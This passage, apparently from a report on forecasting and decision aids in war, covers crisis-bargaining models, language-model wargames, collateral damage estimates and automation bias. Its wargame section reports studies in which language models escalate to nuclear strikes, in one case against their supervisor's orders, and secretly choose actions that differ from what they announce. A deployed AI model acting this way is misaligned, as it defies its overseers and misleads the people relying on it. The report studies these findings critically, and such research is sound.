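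American analysts, who had no such model, also misjudged the other government. Two US intelligence estimates in 1984 stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict, even though Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland had gone on heightened alert in November 1983. The alert came during Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The American officers in charge chose not to respond. The Advisory Board thought they were right but had acted on instinct, because nobody had told them what the alert might mean.

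The Board wanted future estimates to weigh each explanation by how likely it was and by how much harm would follow from wrongly dismissing it. Suppose analysts in 1984 had thought there was a 20% chance that the Soviet fear was real and an 80% chance that it was propaganda. If wrongly dismissing real fear would do 100 units of harm and wrongly dismissing propaganda would do five, the expected harm would be 20 units for dismissing the fear and four for dismissing the propaganda. On these numbers, NATO should have planned its exercises as if the fear were real, even though propaganda was more likely.

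### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

VRYAN represented each country by a single number for its power. The American political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita built a model that instead represents the people within a government. Experts list everyone with a say in a decision and estimate what outcome each person wants, how much influence they have, and how much they care about the issue compared with other issues.

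Suppose the enemy has lost the river line and must decide how much of a disputed province to give up. On the scale, 0 means fighting on for all of it and 100 means leaving it completely.

| Actor | Position | Influence | Interest | Weight (influence × interest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 10 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| President | 40 | 70 | 0.6 | 42 |
| Finance ministry | 90 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |

The program compares the positions two at a time, and each actor backs the one closer to its own. The president's position (40) beats the army's (10) by 87 to 80, because the finance ministry backs the president's. It also beats the finance ministry's position, by 122 to 45. The first forecast is therefore 40, a partial withdrawal.

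The program then works out who would gain by putting pressure on whom. Suppose the army tries to move the president from 40 to 10. The model treats the president's interest, 0.6, as the chance that he resists. If he gives way, the army gains 30 points. If he resists, the finance ministry takes his side, and the army's chance of winning is its share of the total weight, 80 ÷ 167 ≈ 0.48. Suppose a loss would force the army to accept 40, which costs it 30 points. Then

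expected gain = 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × (0.48 × 30 − 0.52 × 30) ≈ 11

The army expects to gain, so it applies pressure. The full model also accounts for attitudes to risk and what might happen if the army did nothing. It repeats the calculation for every pair of actors, shifts the positions of those who would concede, and starts another round from the new positions. It stops when further rounds change little.

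Small changes in the experts' estimates can change the forecast a great deal. If they rate the army's interest at 0.9 instead of 0.8, its weight rises to 90, more than the other two combined. The first forecast then falls from 40 to 10, so a slight difference in one expert's opinion changes the forecast from a partial withdrawal to a decision to fight on. A simple weighted average of the three positions would fall only from 39 to 37.

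The CIA used a commercial forecasting model called Policon from 1982 on issues in more than 30 countries. Stanley Feder of the CIA reported in *Factions and Policon* (1987) that its forecasts were right about 90% of the time. He gave the same figure for the agency's ordinary analysis, though people often quote it in the model's favour. He saw Policon's advantage as precision, because it hit the "bull's eye" about twice as often as ordinary analysis did.

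Policon took its inputs from experts, so some of the gain may have come from making them state a position and a weight for every actor. Comparing the model with a simple average of the same inputs helps to separate this effect from that of the model's own calculation. Robert Thomson and colleagues made such comparisons for European Union legislation in *The European Union Decides* (2006) and found that a weighted average did at least as well as more elaborate bargaining models.

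The choice of cases is another problem. The method suits disputes in which experts can name the participants and some bargain is likely. Most of the forecasts made for governments and companies are also private, so outsiders can't count the misses. Bueno de Mesquita did publish some in advance, including a 1984 forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini, as they did in 1989. That forecast was impressive, but a few well-known successes don't show how often the method is right.

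A crisis also makes the inputs harder to get. Only a few Politburo members took part in security decisions during the war scare, and the Advisory Board found that the United States knew very little about how the Kremlin made those decisions. An American analyst filling in the table above for Moscow in 1983 would have had to guess most of the numbers.

### Language models that play states

Researchers using a language model describe a country and a crisis in words and ask the model what the country should do. They don't need a list of officials with weights.

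In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same language model play eight invented nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn a nation could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for 150 simulations in all.

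The researchers scored every action for escalation: −2 for de-escalating, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the 14 days. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat chose in that situation, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. The share was 7% for a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

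The scores add up everything a nation does, so they are less informative than the shares of violent and nuclear actions. In the neutral situation, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama-2-Chat 4.4, although GPT-4 never used violence and Llama-2-Chat sometimes used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions.

All five models are long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar behaviour in 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. However, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple changes, which any user could make, greatly reduced escalation in an existing wargame of this type. The tendency to escalate therefore seems to depend heavily on how the user sets up the model.

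Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with OpenAI models playing the same US-China crisis. People and models broadly agreed on the overall approach but differed on individual actions. Descriptions of the players barely affected the models' responses, and telling a model that its team consisted of pacifists, or of aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference. Lamparth and colleagues write that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" than the experts'. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) makes a stronger claim about the same study, describing the models as significantly more aggressive.

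### What deadlines changed

In his own study, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which gave 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number that the models didn't see: 125 for nuclear signalling, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for the battlefield), 850 for threatening an all-out strike and 1,000 for carrying it out.

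Some scenarios had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under a deadline. Its typical highest level of escalation in a game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. It reached full nuclear war twice, but only because the game sometimes simulated accidents that made an action more escalatory than the one chosen. Claude's typical highest level was about 850 with or without a deadline.

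These are small numbers. If deadlines made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins came in games with deadlines. The deadlines also came with different stories, such as a regime fighting for survival, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the stakes. A fairer test would run each story twice, once with a deadline and once without.

The game also rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory. This may help explain why no model picked any of the eight options for making concessions. A real leader may save a city or an alliance by giving ground, but a player who does so in this game mostly moves closer to losing.

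Payne's most useful result for a planner may be how well the models predicted one another. Their predictions were fairly accurate in games without deadlines, where Claude's missed by 85 points on average. With a deadline, the same reasoning could fail badly. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it carried out. On the last turn, Gemini cited that pattern and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear one. An analyst who had tested a forecasting method only in crises without deadlines would have had no warning of this kind of error.

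### The same model in three studies

Two studies from August 2026 included models released that year. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision, the last move in an invented board game in which launching a nuclear weapon always wins and the opponent can't retaliate. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, eight models recommended one of five options to a real country: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

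GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and in Payne's.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | lead a state through a crisis of up to 40 turns | 64% of games |
| Touchent | make the last move in a game that launching wins | 93% to 100% of answers |
| Jensen and colleagues | choose one of five options for a named country | under 2% of answers |

The first figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it only one. The last two figures both come from single decisions, but they are almost opposites. GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear use therefore depends on whether its task is to win a game or to advise a government, so there is no general rate for a planner to use.

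Details unrelated to the crisis can also affect a model's decisions. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to think in English raised the English rate to 93%. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

Models often gave different answers to the same question. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option (a threat or actual use) in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. That figure was 13% for Gemini and 42% for DeepSeek. A staff that asks only once may act on an answer that the model wouldn't repeat. Asking several times would reveal the variation, but it wouldn't show which answer was right. Gemini was the most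 consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

Threats were much more common than use, making up between 8% and 22% of each model's answers. Models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10% when advising the United States. This gap could reflect real differences in policy or what people write about North Korea. Jensen and colleagues had no expert answers for comparison, and they don't claim to know which explanation is right.

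### Playing a state and predicting one

How a model acts when it plays a state is weak evidence of what the real state will do, though it matters a great deal to anyone who might take the model's advice. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says that it does not aim to claim that models behave as human leaders or states do. A model that plays aggressively could still predict a cautious leader's choices well if asked, and a restrained model could be poor at predicting what an aggressive leader would do.

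The closest comparison between models and people making the same choices comes from training exercises. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the briefings and options that groups of students had used in simulated crises over Taiwan, the Middle East, the Arctic and a wildfire. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second round, which the wildfire exercise lacked, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. This was no better than chance, since each decision had three to six options and random picks would have matched 17% to 33% of the time. The models may have chosen more wisely than the students, but they did not predict what the students would do. The comparison is also limited to students, who are easier to study than cabinets.

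*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares how models behave in a simulated dispute over Greenland with how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. This comparison can show that a model threatens force far more often than governments have. Similar rates would be weaker evidence that a model can project what governments will do. If states threatened force in 30% of past crises and a model did so in 30% of simulated ones, the model could still be threatening force in crises where a government would not.

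The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests prediction directly by collecting probabilities from people and language models before anyone knows the answers. The institute scores them with a version of the Brier score that adjusts for question difficulty, and lower scores are better. In October 2025 it reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4.5, so much or all of that gap may have closed.

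Even matching the best human forecasters on ForecastBench would not be enough for a commander. The benchmark mixes questions about conflict with questions about share prices, economic statistics and the weather, so a model could do well overall and badly on wars.

Tests of forecasting are also limited by how long questions take to resolve. A question about next week or next month can be scored soon, but one about how a war will look in three years takes three years to score. People have a poor record on such long-range questions. Philip Tetlock followed 284 political experts for about two decades and found that many did little better than chance on questions several years ahead. A president, however, may have to answer a threat within hours, and few test questions resolve that fast.

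Rare events also have little effect on an average score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about whether one country will attack another in the coming month, and an attack follows in ten cases. A forecaster who always answers 1% scores 0.0099. Another, who answers 50% on 20 questions, including all ten followed by attacks, and 0% on the rest, scores 0.005. Any government would prefer the second forecaster, but the difference in score is only about 0.005, a quarter of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. On a broad test, small gains on questions about share prices could easily hide it.

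Finally, most test questions are about what will happen, but a commander at the river needs to know what the enemy's government will do if the brigade crosses and what it will do if the brigade waits. Only the forecast for the option the commander chooses can be scored against what happened.

### Few cases, secrets and reactions

Crisis models are hard to validate against history because there are so few cases. Payne points out that in 80 years of nuclear weapons, no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use. If there had been 20 comparable crises, each with a 14% chance of nuclear use, all 20 would still have ended without it about 5% of the time. The record therefore can't be used to rule out a risk that high, let alone to decide between a model that puts the risk at 1% and one that puts it at 5%. This calculation also assumes that the crises were alike, although the weapons,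 leaders and alliances changed throughout.

Language models are harder to test on famous crises because their training data includes accounts of how those crises ended. A model that correctly "predicts" that Khrushchev will withdraw his missiles from Cuba may be repeating what it was trained on. Researchers can change the names or invent a crisis, but the Cuban crisis may still be recognisable under other names, and an invented crisis has no real outcome to compare with the prediction.

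Secrecy makes past crises less useful for testing models than they look. The Cuban missile crisis is unusually well documented on the American side, with 43 hours of recorded meetings, but the US government learned only decades later that Soviet troops on the island had had tactical nuclear warheads. A model tested on what American officials believed in 1962 would have been tested on an inaccurate account of the crisis.

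The forecast itself can change the outcome. Suppose an enemy will attack with probability 0.8 if Blue does nothing, and Blue strengthens its defences in proportion to the probability that it forecasts, f. The chance of an attack then becomes

p = 0.8 − 0.6f

If Blue's staff forecasts 0.8 and the army acts on it, the chance falls to 0.32, and over many such cases the staff will appear to have exaggerated the danger. The only forecast that matches its own result is 0.5. If preparations frighten the enemy instead of deterring him, the relationship might be

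p = 0.2 + 0.75f

A system like VRYAN can make an attack more likely by forecasting one. A warning of attack puts forces on alert, the other side sees the alert and prepares, and those preparations feed into the next warning. For example, the chance of attack might be 0.2 if nobody acted on a warning, but rise to 0.8 when a government acts on a forecast of 0.8. That forecast would look perfectly calibrated even though it had raised the risk.

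In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that some forecast will still come true after people react to it, as long as their reactions change smoothly with the forecast. The reactions of an enemy who wants to surprise Blue may not change smoothly. If he learns the forecast probability of an attack, attacks whenever it is below 0.5 and holds back otherwise, every forecast will be wrong. Keeping the forecast secret helps, but he may infer it from Blue's troop movements.

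In May 1973 Israel partly mobilised after signs that Egypt was preparing to attack, although military intelligence had rated war unlikely. No attack came, which made the intelligence assessment look sound, but it was hard to tell whether the mobilisation had deterred Egypt or the danger had never been serious. In early October military intelligence again rated war unlikely, and Israel put off mobilising its reserves until the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

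In a record of only forecasts and outcomes, the May assessment would have counted as a success. Staffs that want to learn from their forecasts also need to record how their own side responded. When a forecaster calls war unlikely and no attack comes, that is much weaker evidence of a good forecast if the forecaster's side mobilised than if it did nothing.

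## How accurate are estimates of civilian harm made before a strike?

A collateral damage estimate is a calculation, made before a strike, of the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects. US forces routinely make these estimates. Many commanders act on them, though few act on computed forecasts of what a government will do. A staff may have days to study a target on a planned list, but only minutes for one that appears during the fighting, such as a gun that has started firing at a bridge.

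Estimates of civilian harm should be easier to check than most projections, because someone can visit the site afterwards and count the dead. But armies seldom publish their estimates and often don't visit the site, so much of the evidence comes from strikes that went badly wrong.

### How the US method works

A 2009 version of the US instruction, issued by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is public. It takes a staff through five questions:

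1. Has the staff positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would another weapon, or another way of attacking, spare them and still achieve the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

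To answer the second question, the staff draws a zone around the target, using tables of how far each weapon's blast and fragments reach. It then looks for civilian buildings inside the zone and checks a no-strike list of schools, hospitals, places of worship and other protected sites. If it finds any, it tries a smaller bomb, a fuze that makes the bomb explode underground, or a different angle or hour. It counts people only if these changes aren't enough. In simplified form, the count for each building is

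casualties = floor area affected × people per square metre × share of them killed or injured

The first and last terms depend mainly on the weapon and are based on firing tests, physics and records of earlier strikes. The middle term comes from standard figures for each type of building by day and by night, or from recent observations if the staff has any. According to the instruction, the method can't predict secondary explosions, such as from ammunition stored at the target, or allow for people who move into the area unexpectedly.

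Each operation has its own limit on expected civilian deaths, above which a more senior person must decide whether to strike. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the limit was about 30. The New York Times reported that July that commanders had referred more than 50 strikes above the limit to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, and that he had approved them all. The more senior person usually works from the same estimate as the commander, and if an error puts that estimate below the limit, the strike is not referred at all.

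### A correct blast estimate and a wrong total

Suppose the brigade at the river wants to bomb an artillery command post on the far bank at night. A 400-square-metre workshop stands next to the post. The staff's table gives one person per 40 square metres for a workshop at night, and firing tests suggest that the bomb will kill or injure 30% of the people inside. The brigade commander can approve a strike with up to five expected civilian casualties.

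| | Staff's estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area affected | 400 m² | 400 m² |
| People inside | 10 | 80 |
| Share killed or injured | 30% | 30% |
| **Civilian casualties** | **3** | **24** |

The bomb performs exactly as the tests predicted, but families who fled the fighting have been sleeping in the workshop, so casualties are eight times the estimate. An error in the blast figure would have mattered much less. With ten people inside, a true casualty rate of 20% or 40% would have meant two or four casualties, both still under the limit.

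The staff could have allowed for this without knowing who was there. If it had thought there was one chance in ten that 80 people were sheltering in the workshop, the expected number inside would have been

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 80 = 17

and the expected casualties 17 × 0.3 = 5.1, just enough to send the decision to a higher commander. By entering only the most likely number, the staff removed the possibility that should have worried it most.

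More time can greatly improve these estimates. An hour spent watching the workshop's door might reveal the families, whereas an extra hour of game-tree search adds only a turn or two. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report for the International Committee of the Red Cross on military decision software, notes that armies already recognise "tactical patience", or deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. But a drone can't see through a roof, and people who fear air strikes tend to stay indoors.

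The formula also counts only people in buildings that the staff have recognised as civilian. If the staff mistake a school for a barracks, they treat it as part of the target, and the estimate leaves out the children inside.

### Estimates and later findings

The most favourable figures come from Gregory McNeal, an American law professor who studied US practice in Iraq and Afghanistan through interviews and military documents. He reported in 2011 that fewer than 1% of pre-planned strikes that went through the method had harmed civilians. He attributed the harm to mistaken identification of the target in 70% of these cases and to a weapon malfunction in 22%. In the remaining 8%, commanders had expected the harm and accepted it. So when civilians were hurt, the estimate had usually not predicted it, and the most common mistake occurred at the first of the five questions, before anyone estimated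 casualties.

McNeal's figures exclude strikes on targets that appeared at short notice. They also depend on the military noticing the harm, which is the more serious weakness.

Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal checked official counts of civilian deaths against evidence on the ground in *The Uncounted*, a 2017 New York Times Magazine investigation into the air war against Islamic State. They chose three areas in northern Iraq that the group had held, tried to find every air strike there, and examined 103. One in five had killed civilians. The US-led coalition's figure was about one in 157, so the rate they found was 31 times as high. They found no Islamic State target near about half of the deadly strikes, and many of those strikes seemed to have been based on poor or outdated intelligence.

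These were populated areas, while the coalition's rate covered all of Iraq, including strikes in open desert. Residents may also have forgotten strikes that hurt nobody. Even if they forgot half of those strikes, the rate would still be about one in nine, or 17 times the official figure. Neither problem easily explains a gap this large.

Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's own assessments of alleged civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria and visited many of the sites. The Times published the results in December 2021. The military cited misidentification in only 4% of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of civilian casualties. The Pentagon opened a file only if somebody had alleged harm, so these percentages describe failures and can't show how often an ordinary estimate is right.

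In one case in the files, from July 2016, US special operations forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, a village in northern Syria, and reported 85 fighters dead. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where farming families were sheltering for the night, and that more than 120 villagers had died.

Before Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, northern Iraq, in June 2015, the planners expected no civilian deaths. The explosives inside the factory blew up and wrecked the surrounding district, where displaced people were living. Researchers from Utrecht University and the Dutch peace organisation PAX later counted at least 85 civilian deaths. The tests had measured the Dutch bombs correctly, but the method could not include the explosives in the factory, which caused most of the blast.

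None of these studies compares estimates with outcomes for a representative set of strikes, so nobody outside the armed forces can say how well calibrated the estimates are, for example whether strikes estimated to cause three casualties cause three on average, or ten, or none. Armed forces have the estimates and could make the comparison, but only if they also investigated strikes that nobody had complained about.

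### Kabul, 2021

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, a US drone crew fired a Hellfire missile at a white Toyota. US forces had followed the car for about eight hours and believed it carried explosives for another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

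The missile hit the intended car, so the physical part of the projection seems to have been correct, but the staff was wrong about who was driving and who was in the courtyard. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that the errors came from confirmation bias (reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and poor communication. He found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before launch, but only to someone looking for one. He recommended new procedures for checking whether civilians are present. His public summary contained no numerical estimate of expected civilian harm.

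The first official assessment of the result was also wrong. Military officials cited a large second explosion as evidence that the car had held a bomb, but later concluded that a propane tank was the most likely cause. If journalists had not gone to the house, the strike might have entered the records as an accurate identification with few civilian deaths, and anyone using those records to improve future estimates would have been misled.

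### Maven in the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 had far more targets than a staff could study at leisure. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces, using the Maven Smart System, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The first day's pace averages about one target every 86 seconds, though staffs can prepare many targets before a war starts.

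Maven, made by Palantir, combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a Pentagon official said it also picked the unit best placed to hit each target and generated courses of action that covered the direction of attack and the munitions. The choice of munition directly affects civilian harm. No public account explains whether or how Maven's recommendations were connected to the collateral damage estimates.

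The published accuracy figures for Maven measure how well it identifies objects. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, put its accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and below 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather. These figures are old, and judging whether a building is in civilian use is a different task, harder than recognising a truck. Still, they show that the answer to the method's first question can contain a large error before anyone calculates the blast.

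### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. In April, the local prosecutor announced a total of 156 dead, including 120 pupils and an unborn child. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168. President Trump has said he doesn't think the United States was responsible, but several news organisations have quoted US officials who confirm American involvement.

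The school shared a walled compound with a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, and its building had once belonged to the base. According to an analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. Anyone comparing old and new images could have seen the change about nine years before the strike.

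Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that, according to a US official, one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but the finding wasn't shared widely enough between agencies and the people who developed the target didn't know. Wes Bryant, who had worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was known to be out of date and that staff cuts under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had stopped work on updating it.

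The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the target-development platform had also repeatedly shown users general alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said that officials ignored these warnings for "expediency".

Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Pentagon investigators named reliance on AI-assisted targeting as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and old satellite images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor notes that reviewers could easily have mistaken the whole site for a military one if they relied on the old data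 and didn't compare newer satellite photos with earlier ones.

These accounts can be reconciled. If the database wrongly listed the building as part of a base, a program that read the entry correctly would repeat the error, and so would a careful officer. Software could still have made the result worse by leaving less time for someone to check a newer picture.

No public evidence shows the results of any civilian harm projection made before this strike, or whether the staff made one for that building. If the staff believed the school was part of the base, the method, correctly applied, could have produced an estimate of zero civilian deaths there. This is an inference from how the method works, and the Pentagon's findings could contradict it.

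A correct label would not have shown how many people were at the school either. The strike came at about 11:16 on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran but not in the United States. The school reportedly had 264 pupils. After bombs began falling on Tehran that morning, staff called parents to collect their children, and many parents say they had half an hour or less before the missiles hit. Several parents died. Because pupils were leaving and parents were arriving, a count made at ten o'clock would have been out of date by the time of the strike.

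The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, he submitted a first version of his report in April and Central Command has held it since. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes calls in July for its release. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, said Hegseth's advisers had put off publication until after the 3 November elections. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon still had not released the findings on 26 November. It had accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike less than a month after that strike.

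### Old data and long target lists

Even a small share of outdated entries can cause great harm when a target list is long. Suppose one target in 1,000 starts being used by civilians each year and nobody records it. If the data are ten years old, about 1% of the entries are wrong. An officer who checks 20 targets would probably find no errors and conclude that the list was accurate. A force that strikes 1,000 targets in a day would hit about ten places that civilians had begun to use.

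More accurate weapons and better blast models would not remove those ten entries from the list. Checking the entries against newer information might remove some, and computers are well suited to that. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. In Minab, public information already showed a school on the site. The proposal would help less with families sheltering in a workshop, because maps don't show them. An enemy could also label a barracks as a clinic, but at worst that would prompt a closer look, which does much less harm than an attack on a real clinic.

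Another simple change would be to print the age of each input beside the estimate. A commander who reads "Three expected casualties, building use last confirmed in 2016, occupancy from a standard table" has a reason to ask for a new picture that "three" alone would not give. The reported alerts before Minab suggest that such a label is not enough if officers are free to skip it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence there as a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the laws of war require.

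Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and that AI which copies current practice can make the same error faster. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. Checking AI-assisted strikes starts with identifying them, and the US military may be unable to do that. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that when reporters asked about one deadly strike, a US military spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific air strikes. Unless commands start recording when they use AI, they can't compare the civilian toll of strikes planned with and without it.

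## How well can people check a projection under time pressure?

According to the U.S. Department of War, one of the DASH-2 tools produced 6,000 solutions in an hour. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take 100 hours. The tools ranked their solutions, so one person could read the top three for each of the 20 or so problems in an hour. But that reviewer would have to trust the ranking and would miss any better plan ranked below third.

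Target lists are shorter, but each entry needs more care. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at every stage. If each review took ten minutes, a single stage would take 167 hours for the 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the war with Iran, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A headquarters could do that, but it would occupy roughly the whole team of 20 that, with Maven's help, had replaced a targeting staff of 2,000.

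### What a hurried review lets through

Reviewers make two kinds of mistake: they accept bad proposals and reject good ones. Suppose 70% of a tool's proposals are valid, and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of the valid ones and catch 80% of the bad ones. Out of every 100 proposals, they accept 66.5 good ones and 6 bad ones:

6 ÷ (66.5 + 6) ≈ 8%

If time pressure reduces the share of bad proposals that reviewers catch to 40%, they accept 18 of the 30 bad ones, and the share of accepted proposals that are bad rises to about 21%. With no review, it would be 30%.

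| Valid proposals | Bad proposals that reviewers catch | Share of accepted proposals that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 8% |
| 70% | 40% | 21% |
| 97% | 80% | 0.6% |
| 97% | 40% | 1.9% |

A better tool helps more than a better reviewer here, but it also means that a larger share of the reviewer's rejections are mistakes. If 97% of 6,000 proposals are valid, 180 are bad. Careful reviewers would reject 144 of those and 291 good ones, so about two out of three rejections would be mistakes. Reviewers who noticed this might reasonably stop rejecting anything, and then all 180 bad proposals would get through.

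### Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected

The catch rates above are invented, but psychologists have measured something similar in experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking because a machine produced it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement.

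In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a recommendation then appeared, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the person could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

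People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a little more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret that peak as overconfidence among beginners. But the advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

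Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Cadets did not follow a right recommendation 44.4% of the time, almost the same as the comparison group's 45.1%.

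These shares are based on all such rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The figures for rejecting right advice are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues counted 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as expected if they included rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The gap between cadets and the public in accepting wrong advice is therefore better evidence than the apparent finding that both groups were far too suspicious of the advice.

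Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain that gap, though they don't claim to have proved it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right against 52%, and they took the test three years later. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. The cadets were on an introductory course, and none had been awake for two days, so the results may not apply to experienced or exhausted officers.

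### Advice from language models

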